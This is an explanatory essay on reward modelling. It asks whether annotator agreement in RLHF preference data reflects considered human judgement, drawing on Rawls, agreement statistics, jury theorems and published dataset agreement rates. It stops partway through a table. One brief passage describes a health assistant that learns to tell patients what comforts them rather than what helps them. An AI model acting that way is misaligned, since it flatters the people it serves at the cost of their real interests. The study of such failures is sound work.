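# Does annotator agreement measure considered human judgement in reward modelling?

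## What a preference label records and what considered judgement means

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Annotators, who may be paid or volunteers, compare two responses and mark the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use its predictions as the score that the language model is trained to raise. The method suits qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, drew on 95 papers about such feedback and considered it still unclear how to collect and use it efficiently and without bias, especially for subjective preferences and values.

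Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same label to the same item. Researchers commonly treat it as a sign that the labels are good. High agreement means that several people made the same choice under the same conditions, but it doesn't show whether they would stand by that choice after careful thought. That depends on what a label contains and what careful thought would add.

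### From two responses to a trained model

A language model produces two responses to a prompt. An annotator reads both, usually with the developer's written instructions at hand, and rates which is better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, which forced annotators to lean one way or the other, and a five-point scale on which they could call the responses about the same. Before training, however, almost everyone reduces the rating to a preference label, which records only that one response was "chosen" and the other "rejected". An annotator who could barely separate the two responses therefore leaves the same label as one who thought the rejected response dangerous. If the developer collects the label only once, it is a snapshot label.

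The reward model gives each response a number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two such numbers into the probability that an annotator will choose A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 73% that the annotator clicks on A. Adding 5 to both scores would not change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the dataset more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of its probability, which here is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so the less probable label has a larger effect on the scores.

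The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the score difference from the win rate. If A wins three quarters of the comparisons, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The difference is the same whether every annotator wavers, picking A three times out of four, or the group is firmly divided, with three quarters always picking A and the rest always picking B.

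In the last stage, developers fine-tune the language model to produce responses with high scores. Each score combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length into a single number, along with any influence the interface and the framing of the comparison had on the annotator. Lambert traces the justification for using a single number to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern (1947), who proved that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). In his view, essentially none of the axioms holds in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context, and can be circular when the choice is complex. Developers can still fit Bradley-Terry scores to labels from such preferences, and the scores will look the same as if the axioms held.

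### Four things a click can be

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions in this pipeline: that the annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures that preference, and that aggregation (any rule that combines several people's labels into one) recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Most critics have questioned the third assumption, arguing that disagreement may reflect real differences in values, but Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. They grant that the pipeline is a reasonable approximation where annotators understand the criterion in the same way, already hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort them. Many choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad response plausibly meet these conditions. They are more doubtful about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

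They sort responses into four kinds. Most of their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which some annotators scored the same exchange more than once.

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question, an idea that dates back to Converse's surveys of American voters. For example, one annotator scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. Another annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A *measurement artefact* is an answer that results from a fault in the task or a misreading of it. For example, a response that only repeated the prompt received a fair score of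 1 but also a score of 47. A *genuine preference* is a real attitude. It tends to hold over time and across equivalent wordings, fit the person's other attitudes, and predict what the person chooses.

Each kind calls for its own remedy: discarding the label, redesigning the question, repairing the task or training on the answer. The kinds are not sharply distinct, though. Ghafouri and colleagues separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences by asking whether the content gives anyone a plausible basis for a preference, which relies on the analyst's judgement of the content rather than direct evidence of what the annotator thought. Consistency checks also miss cases where annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent.

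A genuine preference may still not be a considered one. An annotator might favour the longer answer every time, whatever the wording, without ever asking herself whether length makes an answer better.

### What makes a judgement considered

The phrase has a history in moral philosophy. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, wanted a class of judgements reliable enough to test ethical principles against, and he gave seven conditions for membership:

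- The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it personally.
- The case involves a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar and not especially difficult sort.
- A careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and everyone concerned has a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain of the verdict.
- The verdict is stable, in that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
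- The judge does not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles, since using it to test those principles would then be circular.

Rawls's standard of competence requires normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, knowledge of the particular facts of the case, an open mind, some awareness of one's own biases, and the ability to imagine other people's interests as if they were one's own. It does not require expertise, and many annotators could meet it if the task gave them the facts and the time.

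Rawls's sixth condition makes agreement part of the definition of considered judgement. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest cannot decide, none of their verdicts counts as considered. But Rawls meant agreement among judges who have first made the inquiry required by the fourth condition, so annotators who agree at a glance meet the sixth condition but not the fourth.

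Twenty years later, Rawls (1971) loosened the account in *A Theory of Justice*. There, considered judgements are those that people make in conditions favourable to the sense of justice. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He dropped agreement between judges from the criteria and declined to ask whether one person's principles match another's. He added the idea of *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches after weighing rival principles and either revising her judgements to fit one of them or keeping her first convictions. He doubted that anyone could reach it fully, and he left open whether it is unique or depends on where the person starts.

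Philosophers in a second tradition start from desires and ask which would survive better information. In a 1979 book, which Sennett examines in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt proposed a procedure misleadingly named "cognitive psychotherapy". A person thinks about the facts relevant to a desire, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable moment. Prestige, reward, punishment and evaluative language must not influence the outcome. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this procedure or arise from it.

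Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagined a fully informed and fully rational version of a person, and asked what that version would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. His informed counterpart knows this and knows that Lonnie doesn't much like clear fluids, but would still want him to want them. Murphy (1999) points out two differences between Brandt's account and Railton's. Brandt requires only established facts, while Railton requires full information, and only Railton asks about second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire.

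Political scientists have come closer to measuring considered judgement. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell contrast what the public thinks with what it would think if it had more information and gave an issue more earnest thought. In *The Kaposvár Deliberative Poll*, Fishkin, Lengyel and colleagues (2022) call the reactions that ordinary polls collect "top of the head". *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, by Fishkin, lists good conditions for deliberation, which are accurate evidence for and against each option, extended discussion, and answers to the participants' questions. Fishkin wants members of the public to judge trade-offs between values, and does not aim to turn them into experts.

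Together, these accounts suggest a working definition of a considered judgement as one a person would stand by after adequate time, relevant information and reflection, and, on some accounts, discussion with others. An experimenter cannot consult Lonnie's informed counterpart, but she can give annotators more time and relevant facts, show them the same pair again, let them hear from people who chose differently, and check later whether they still hold the new verdict. The later check helps guard against a verdict that only reflects the last thing the annotator read.

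Discussion is the contested item on this list. Fishkin treats it as central, but Brandt rules out the influence of prestige, and that would exclude much of what happens when people talk. Fishkin limits the pressure to conform by collecting final opinions in confidential questionnaires. Railton cautions that merely reflecting on a preference tends to change the preference a person then expresses. This applies to every item on the list, so a second look may create a judgement as well as reveal one.

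### Agreement, stability, correctness and endorsement

Four properties of a label are easy to confuse, and each rests on a different comparison.

| Property | What one compares |
|---|---|
| Agreement between people | Labels from different annotators on the same pair |
| Stability within a person | One annotator's labels on the same pair on different days |
| Factual correctness | The label and the facts, whatever anyone thinks |
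| Endorsement on reflection | The label and the same annotator's considered judgement |

A preference label can differ from considered judgement, as a hypothetical case shows. A user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do about back pain. Response A is warm and fluent, recommends ibuprofen and gives a dose. Response B is full of qualifications, but it warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. On the facts, the right label is B.

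Annotators can agree on a label and later change their minds. For example, five annotators all choose A when they first see the pair, but three of them choose B a week later, and all five reject their first label once they learn about the interaction.

An annotator's preference can be stable without being shared or considered. Suppose one annotator chooses response A every time she sees a particular pair because she likes its smooth prose, while her colleagues split evenly. She has never noticed that A is missing a warning, and when someone points this out, she is appalled at her choice.

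A label can be correct even when nobody supports it, including the annotator who recorded it. Suppose an annotator in a hurry clicks B by accident, and B happens to be medically correct. His colleagues favour A, and so does he the next day. He still favours A after some thought, because he believes that a nervous reader will give up on a heavily qualified answer like B.

*Endorsement alone.* An annotator comparing two answers about a drug chooses A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Given an afternoon and the drug's leaflet, she settles on A because she reasons that the user's doctor must already have given the warning and that a plain answer is worth more. Monday's label now has her considered endorsement, even though her colleagues all chose B and A still omits a serious risk.

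The last case shows why considered judgement cannot replace checking facts. People can reflect on a question and still be wrong, particularly when they rely on a guess about what someone else has already said.

### Whether considered judgement is the right target

For some comparisons, the annotator's first reaction may be what a developer should want. Lambert observes that developers turn to preferences where there is no right answer, and gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. People read such a poem once, in a few seconds, and its main purpose is to have an effect in that time. An annotator who spends half an hour on the comparison may come to prefer the poem that is easier to defend over the one readers would enjoy. First reactions matter for tone too, because later reflection does not undo the coldness of a reply that sounded cold on first reading.

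Advice is different because its effects come later. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a health assistant that learns to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Lonnie's craving for milk is similar, because it is real but a poor guide to what is good for him. On questions of safety and public values, Fishkin adds that general commitments such as liberty or equality soon become slogans outside a concrete choice, so people have to weigh them in context, and they do this much better after discussion. Experts cannot simply do this for everyone else, because they would still need a source for the values they apply.

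Some philosophers distrust the ideal of considered judgement. *On the limits of idealized values* examines idealizing subjectivism, the view that a thing is valuable for a person because she would favour it after some process of idealization, such as gaining full information. It argues that a person's hypothetical selves cannot determine what she should value unless she chooses to let them. Sennett raises a different worry, that Brandt's definition makes a compulsive eater's craving rational if it persists when she fully understands the danger.

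The worry about authority is much weaker for the modest version of considered judgement that an experiment can produce, because the second verdict comes from the actual annotator, who has seen the relevant facts and can keep her first answer if she likes. Sennett's objection still applies, because a prejudice that survives an afternoon's reflection would count as considered. Rawls also left open the possibility that people who start with different views will still disagree after reflection. If they do, a group of annotators has no single considered judgement for a reward model to learn.

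A reasonable way to decide whether a quick reaction is good evidence of a response's quality is to ask whether the response has effects that outlast the reading of it. A poem mostly doesn't, while advice on an ibuprofen dose does. Many responses contain elements of both kinds. In the warfarin case, a quick reaction is good evidence about the warmth of answer A's tone, but not about the safety of omitting the warning. The annotator makes a single choice that covers both, and the stored label doesn't limit that choice to tone, the part she was well placed to judge.

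## What agreement between annotators can prove

Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the same labels can score well on one measure and poorly on another. None of these measures can show whether the annotators are mostly right or whether they reached their answers separately, and those two questions matter more than the choice of measure.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high even when the annotators pay no attention to the items. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two annotators who labelled at random in those proportions would match on 90.5% of items, so observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

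Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two annotators achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is the observed agreement. A_e is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned her labels at random, in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Suppose two annotators review 100 responses and each accepts 90 of them. They both accept 82, they both reject 2, and they split on the remaining 16. Raw agreement is 84%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, about 0.11. Kappa is low because the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 18 responses that at least one of them rejected. The labels would be of little use to a developer looking for bad responses.

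Comparisons between two responses are usually more balanced. If the interface puts the responses in random order, each annotator will pick the left-hand one about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. Raw agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46, which is four times the value for the accept-or-reject task, even though the raw agreement is lower.

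Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement observed among the annotators and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. With squared differences on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa for two annotators and unordered categories, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that it nearly equals Scott's pi, which pools both annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement. The difference between kappa and pi is negligible when the annotators use the labels in similar proportions. In the skewed example, alpha is 0.12.

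The definition of chance can make a much larger difference. An older coefficient, S, assumes that annotators guessing at random would use every category equally often. For the skewed example, S is 0.68 and kappa is 0.11. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported coefficient without knowing which one it is and how often the annotators used each label.

In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), five specialists screened candidate questions for a benchmark on the mathematics of wireless communication, scoring each on a five-point scale. Pairs of specialists gave exactly the same score only 32.5% of the time, although 79.6% of pairs were within one point. On the simpler decision of whether to include a question, they agreed 64.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.164. Kappa was lowered by the skew in their votes, 69.2% of which were to include. But with an even split, the same raw agreement would still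 give a kappa of only 0.28.

### Consistent labels can be wrong

Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, explains reliability with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1 °C on a mercury thermometer and by 0.4 °C on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. But if the manufacturer had printed the mercury thermometer's scale three degrees too low, its readings would be as close to each other as before, and all of them would be wrong. Assessing validity, or how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, requires comparing the readings with something other than each other.

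Reliability is necessary for validity when each item has one right answer. If two annotators choose different responses, one of them must be wrong. Suppose they agree on 73% of comparisons. Half of their labels on the other 27% are wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed 86.5%. It could be as low as 13.5% if they were wrong every time they agreed. High agreement is therefore necessary for high accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Artstein and Poesio make the same point with two witnesses to an event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong about what they saw.

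Some ways of raising agreement don't improve accuracy. If a developer told annotators to prefer whichever response cites more references, they would agree almost perfectly without opening any of the references. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may do so too, because people in a hurry fall back on superficial judgements. If that is right, cutting the time per comparison might raise agreement while making the labels reflect considered judgement less well.

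Agreement between experts does not prove that they are right either. For *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, three experts independently reviewed 30 checkpoints. On one of their two judgements, they were unanimous at 26 checkpoints, with a kappa of 0.81, which most researchers would consider high. Yet the majority verdict differed from the benchmark's label at five of the 30. Either the experts or the benchmark may have been wrong at those five, and the kappa cannot show which. According to the benchmark's documentation, the figures therefore describe the reviewers' consistency, and showing that they applied the correct rule requires separate evidence.

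For matters of taste, labels can be accurate even when annotators disagree. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, contrast radiology, where a tumour is either there or not, with rating jokes, where two people can disagree without either being mistaken. Low agreement about jokes shows that one label cannot represent everyone's judgement, but each person's label may still accurately record what that person finds funny.

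### Why 75% and 25% accuracy look the same

Suppose now that every comparison does have a right answer. It might be the response that is better on the facts, or the one that all the annotators would endorse on reflection. Each annotator picks it with probability p, and their errors are independent, so that one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. Two annotators agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². With only two responses to choose from, annotators who are both wrong must have picked the same one. Therefore:

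P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Replacing p with 1 − p swaps the two terms and leaves the total unchanged. Annotators who are right 75% of the time agree with probability 0.5625 + 0.0625, or about 63%, and so do annotators who are right 25% of the time. A researcher who observes 63% agreement and has no other information can't tell whether her annotators are right 75% or 25% of the time.

Correcting for chance does not show whether annotators are right more often than wrong. In a balanced comparison task, kappa is (2p − 1)², where p is the annotators' accuracy. Squaring removes the sign, so kappa is the same whether accuracy is above 50% or below it by the same amount. The kappa of 0.46 from the earlier example fits an accuracy of either 84% or 16%.

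Adding annotators doesn't help either. Three annotators are unanimous with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, which also stays the same when p and 1 − p are swapped. Statisticians have worked on grading judges without an answer key since Dawid and Skene's study of doctors, and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) credits Platanios with the first proof of exact equations that link patterns of agreement to unknown error rates. Such methods can identify an annotator whose answers are inconsistent with the others'. But the pattern of agreement would be identical if every annotator's right and wrong answers were swapped, so researchers have to either assume that most annotators do better than chance or check some of the answers.

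That assumption is usually reasonable on average, but it is less safe for particular kinds of item. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the comparisons in a dataset, but only 10% of the time on the rest, where the worse answer is more attractive. They agree on 82% of the comparisons in each group. Their overall accuracy is 74%, but the agreement rate is the same as if they were right 90% of the time throughout, and it can't be used to identify the misleading comparisons.

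### Condorcet's jury theorem

Developers sometimes ask several annotators to judge the same pair and keep the majority's choice. The classic argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 analysed majority votes between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his conditions in modern form. One option must be correct, whatever the group decides. The voters must be independent, meaning that whether one voter is correct gives no information about whether another is. Each voter must also be competent, meaning that all have the same probability of being correct and it is above one half. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be correct as the group grows, with a probability that approaches certainty.

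If p is below one half, the same arithmetic makes larger groups worse:

| Accuracy of each annotator | Two annotators agree | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | 76% | 94% |
| 40% | 52% | 32% | 15% |
| 35% | 55% | 24% | 6% |

A developer who measured only agreement could not tell the top row from the bottom row. Hiring 20 more annotators would make the labels much better in one case and much worse in the other.

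### What a shared cue does to a panel

Annotators who never talk to each other can still fail to meet the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating people who do not influence each other as statistically independent, because a common cause can make their answers correlate. Annotators read the same two responses under the same instructions, so if one response is longer or sounds more confident, that may sway them all in the same direction.

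In the extreme case where every annotator picks the longer response, agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. If the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, the labels are right 70% of the time, however many annotators there are. Kappa doesn't correct for this because it only adjusts for how often annotators use each label. With random placement, the longer response is on the left half the time, so a preference for length doesn't make annotators use either label more often.

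In a milder and more realistic version, each annotator picks the longer response 60% of the time and otherwise judges the content, getting it right 65% of the time. Each annotator is then right with probability 0.86 when the longer response is better and 0.26 when it is worse. If the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, individual accuracy is 68% and two annotators agree on about 72% of pairs. A researcher who assumed independence would calculate from that agreement rate that each annotator was right about 83% of the time. She would also overestimate the accuracy of a majority vote. Five independent annotators with 68% accuracy would produce a correct majority 81% of the time, but five who share the length cue do so only 72% of the time, and very large panels level off at 70%.

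The 70% limit is an instance of a general result. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved that when jurors judge from the same evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. Adding jurors cancels out individual mistakes in reading the evidence but can't correct for misleading evidence.

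Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found this effect in real judges in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They asked art professionals and students to guess the market price of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low when they did not recognise a piece. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time. Guessing low was sensible for each professional, but the vote counted the same background knowledge once for every one of them, and this outweighed what some of them could see in the work.

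A similar problem arises when a developer tests a model against human labels. Resnick and colleagues imagine labels that are 90% accurate. A perfect classifier would score 90% against them, but so would a classifier that is only 80% accurate, if it repeated all of the labellers' mistakes and added as many of its own. They also show that no panel of a fixed size is sure to give a classifier the score it would get against the truth, and that a panel of three can misrank two classifiers that a single rater ranks correctly. They stress that this problem arises only where a true answer exists but nobody can obtain it, and where every error does equal harm.

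### When annotators answer different questions

Consensus is good evidence when the annotators judge independently, do better than chance on that kind of item, and understand the question in the same way. A developer can check whether annotators share a preference for longer responses by giving them pairs in which the shorter response is better. She can measure their accuracy by including comparisons with known answers. She can also gather evidence about whether they understand the question in the same way, but this is harder.

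Psychologists who design tests distinguish the construct, the quality they want to measure, from the indicator, the question they use to measure it. A question has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way for everyone who answers it. The criterion "helpful" may lack it, because annotators may take the word to mean informative, supportive or, in a third reading that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, actionable.

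Suppose a user writes that her father has died and asks how to close his bank account. Response A is a checklist of documents and phone calls. Response B offers condolences and suggests that she leave the paperwork until she feels ready. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean actionable picks A, and one who takes it to mean supportive picks B. Repeating the comparison can detect annotators who change their answers, but each of these two could pick the same response every week for a year. They might even agree that B is kinder and that A is better for getting the account closed.

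Annotators with different readings can also agree. If the warmer response in most pairs is also the more informative one, annotators who judge warmth and annotators who judge information will choose the same responses. They will disagree only on pairs like the one about the bank account, and their earlier agreement would give a developer no reason to expect that disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several ways to detect the problem. A researcher can test for differential item functioning by comparing people from different groups who have the same overall level of the quality being measured, and looking for items they answer differently. She can use factor analysis to test whether the same ratings go together in each group. She can also ask annotators what they took the criterion to mean. If annotators hold different values, training separate models for them may make sense, but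 if they have read one word in different ways, the developer should rewrite the question.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is unclear whether voters in a presidential election are being asked who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and each question has its own standard of correctness. Asking annotators "Which response is better?" is at least as ambiguous, because "better" could mean better for the user, better for the public, or more to the annotator's own taste.

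### Finding a wrong consensus without an answer key

Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to detect some mistaken majorities using only the respondents' answers. They ask each person to answer a question and to predict what percentage of other people will give each answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" one.

Their example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know that it is a large and historic city in the state. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the statement were false, as it is, and 90% would say yes if it were true. The majority would say yes in both cases, so its answer doesn't show whether the statement is true. Suppose also that people know these two percentages and start out thinking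 the statement is as likely to be true as false. Someone who answers yes then considers it 60% likely to be true, and predicts that 78% will say yes. Someone who answers no considers it only 20% likely, and predicts 66%. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% actually say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and it is the correct answer.

The extra question helps identify the correct answer where ordinary agreement statistics cannot, because people who know the less obvious fact often also know that most others will miss it. Asking people how confident they are does not do this. In the Philadelphia case, those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues proved that no method based on votes and confidence alone can always find the right answer, even if respondents are perfectly rational.

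They tested the method on 490 items, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals, where students at MIT and Princeton answered, but only 14% on general knowledge. The general knowledge study was the only one to use workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For 81% of its questions, the workers' average prediction was close to an even split, so the predictions added little information to the votes. This is discouraging for preference annotation, because paid online workers are a common source of labels.

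The method also works only if some annotators have the missing information. In the earlier example of a patient on warfarin who asks about back pain, it might select the answer that warns against ibuprofen if a few annotators knew about the interaction and expected most of the others to overlook it. If none of them knew, the method would have no informed minority to find. Prelec and colleagues claim only that it finds the best answer given the evidence that respondents have.

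The method has a more basic problem with matters of value, because its proof assumes that there is one correct answer and that people vote differently depending on what it is. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for panel decisions about artistic merit, but their art study tested it on market prices, which have a factual answer. They also asked each participant to give every work a thumbs up or thumbs down and to predict how others would respond, but left those answers out of the analysis.

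Suppose 40% of annotators think an assistant should joke about religion when a user asks it to, and on average they predicted that 25% would think so. The view is surprisingly popular, but this shows only that people underestimated how many others hold it. The result would be evidence about what is right only if there were a fact for the annotators to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this fact need not be a universal moral truth, and that a standard a society had constructed before the vote would be enough. The annotators' considered judgement could also be such a fact if they would all reach the same one. If reflection would leave 40% in favour of the jokes and 60% against, there is no single answer for the method to find.

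## How much annotators agree in preference datasets, and why they disagree

When two people compare the same pair of model responses, they usually pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time. How developers handle the disagreements affects both the labels they train on and the agreement figures they publish.

### Published agreement rates

The early figures on agreement come from OpenAI's work on summarisation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators read a text and chose the best of several summaries. On Reddit posts, an annotator and one of the paper's authors chose the same summary only 38% of the time.

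OpenAI then moved to pairs of summaries, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators matched the researchers' choices 73% of the time on average. On a narrower set of comparisons, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 77% agreement between annotators and researchers. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The researchers had written the task themselves and still disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, so carelessness among hired annotators can't explain all of the disagreement.

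The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had screened them, partly by selecting candidates whose labels matched the researchers'. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the usually quoted figure is about 63% agreement between researchers and crowd workers.

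Later datasets cover more kinds of task. *HREF* (2024) collected four labels for each pair of responses, and agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 categories of instruction. *RMB* (2024) found much higher agreement on harmlessness than on helpfulness. *TaP* (2025) reported human agreement close to 80%. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave its annotators, a small group of PhD students, a written criterion for each comparison. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators marked every reply they considered acceptable.

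Three datasets from NVIDIA recur below. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected scores for individual responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same responses, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to more than 40,000 comparisons, including code and 13 natural languages. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the individual labels in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair.

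| Source | Task | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Best of several summaries | Author and annotator | 38% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Better of two summaries | Researcher and annotator | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Preferred response | Annotators with each other | 72.6%; 77.3% in the unscreened group |
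| HH-RLHF | Better of two replies | Researcher and crowd worker | About 63% |
| *HREF* | Better of two responses | Four annotators, each against the others | 67% |
| *RMB* | Better of two responses | Annotators with each other | 70% on helpfulness; 86% on harmlessness |
| *TaP* | Better of two responses | Annotators with each other | Close to 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Preference with strength | Four annotators | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
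| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Difference between two scores | Three to five annotators | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| *Omni-Reward* | Preference under a written criterion | PhD students | Alpha 0.701 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Preference with strength | The three closest of three to five annotators | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| *PairPref* | All acceptable replies | Two annotators | 62% on the exact set |

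### Which figures cannot be compared

The 38% from 2019 can't be compared directly with the 73% from 2020, because the 2019 annotators chose among four summaries instead of two. Guessing would produce a match 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. Agreement rates also depend on how ties are treated. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* left out every comparison on which the annotator or the researcher was indifferent. In MultiPref, 26% of the labels are ties, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the dataset to train reward models.

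Kappa falls when one label dominates, so agreement percentages can't be ranked against kappas. In *PairPref*, 99.25% agreement on one question gives a kappa of 0.985, while 97.75% agreement on another gives −0.010.

Weighted kappa also poses a problem because it penalises disagreements by their distance on the rating scale. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Weighted kappa therefore penalises two annotators who slightly favour opposite responses (−1 and 1) no more than two who favour the same response with different strength (−1 and −3), although only the first pair would give a reward model contradictory labels.

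Even for the same responses, measured agreement depends on how researchers ask annotators to judge them. Helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 had a weighted kappa of 0.465 in the initial collection. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.389 comes from subtracting one response's score from the other's, and direct comparisons of the responses reached 0.489 before any filtering.

Some high percentages do not measure agreement between human annotators alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports up to 93% agreement between the original human labels and new annotations made jointly by people and language models. In *TaP*, language model annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. Models with similar training may share biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that they judge better than people.

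### The audit of MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Outsiders could see only the combined label for each item in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 until Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels. Their audit looked for diverging preferences, where annotators favour opposite responses to the same prompt, excluding ties and slight preferences.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators diverged on 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was significant. MultiPref annotators chose a response or called a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 had no direct comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues used the difference between each annotator's two helpfulness scores, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a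 significant one. The divergent pairs include the 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2 on which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

These shares depend on how many people judged each pair. If 70% of people favour A and 30% favour B, three annotators will include at least one from each side 63% of the time, four will 75% of the time, and ten will 97% of the time. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five, and adding more would turn some unanimous pairs into divided ones.

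The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
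| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
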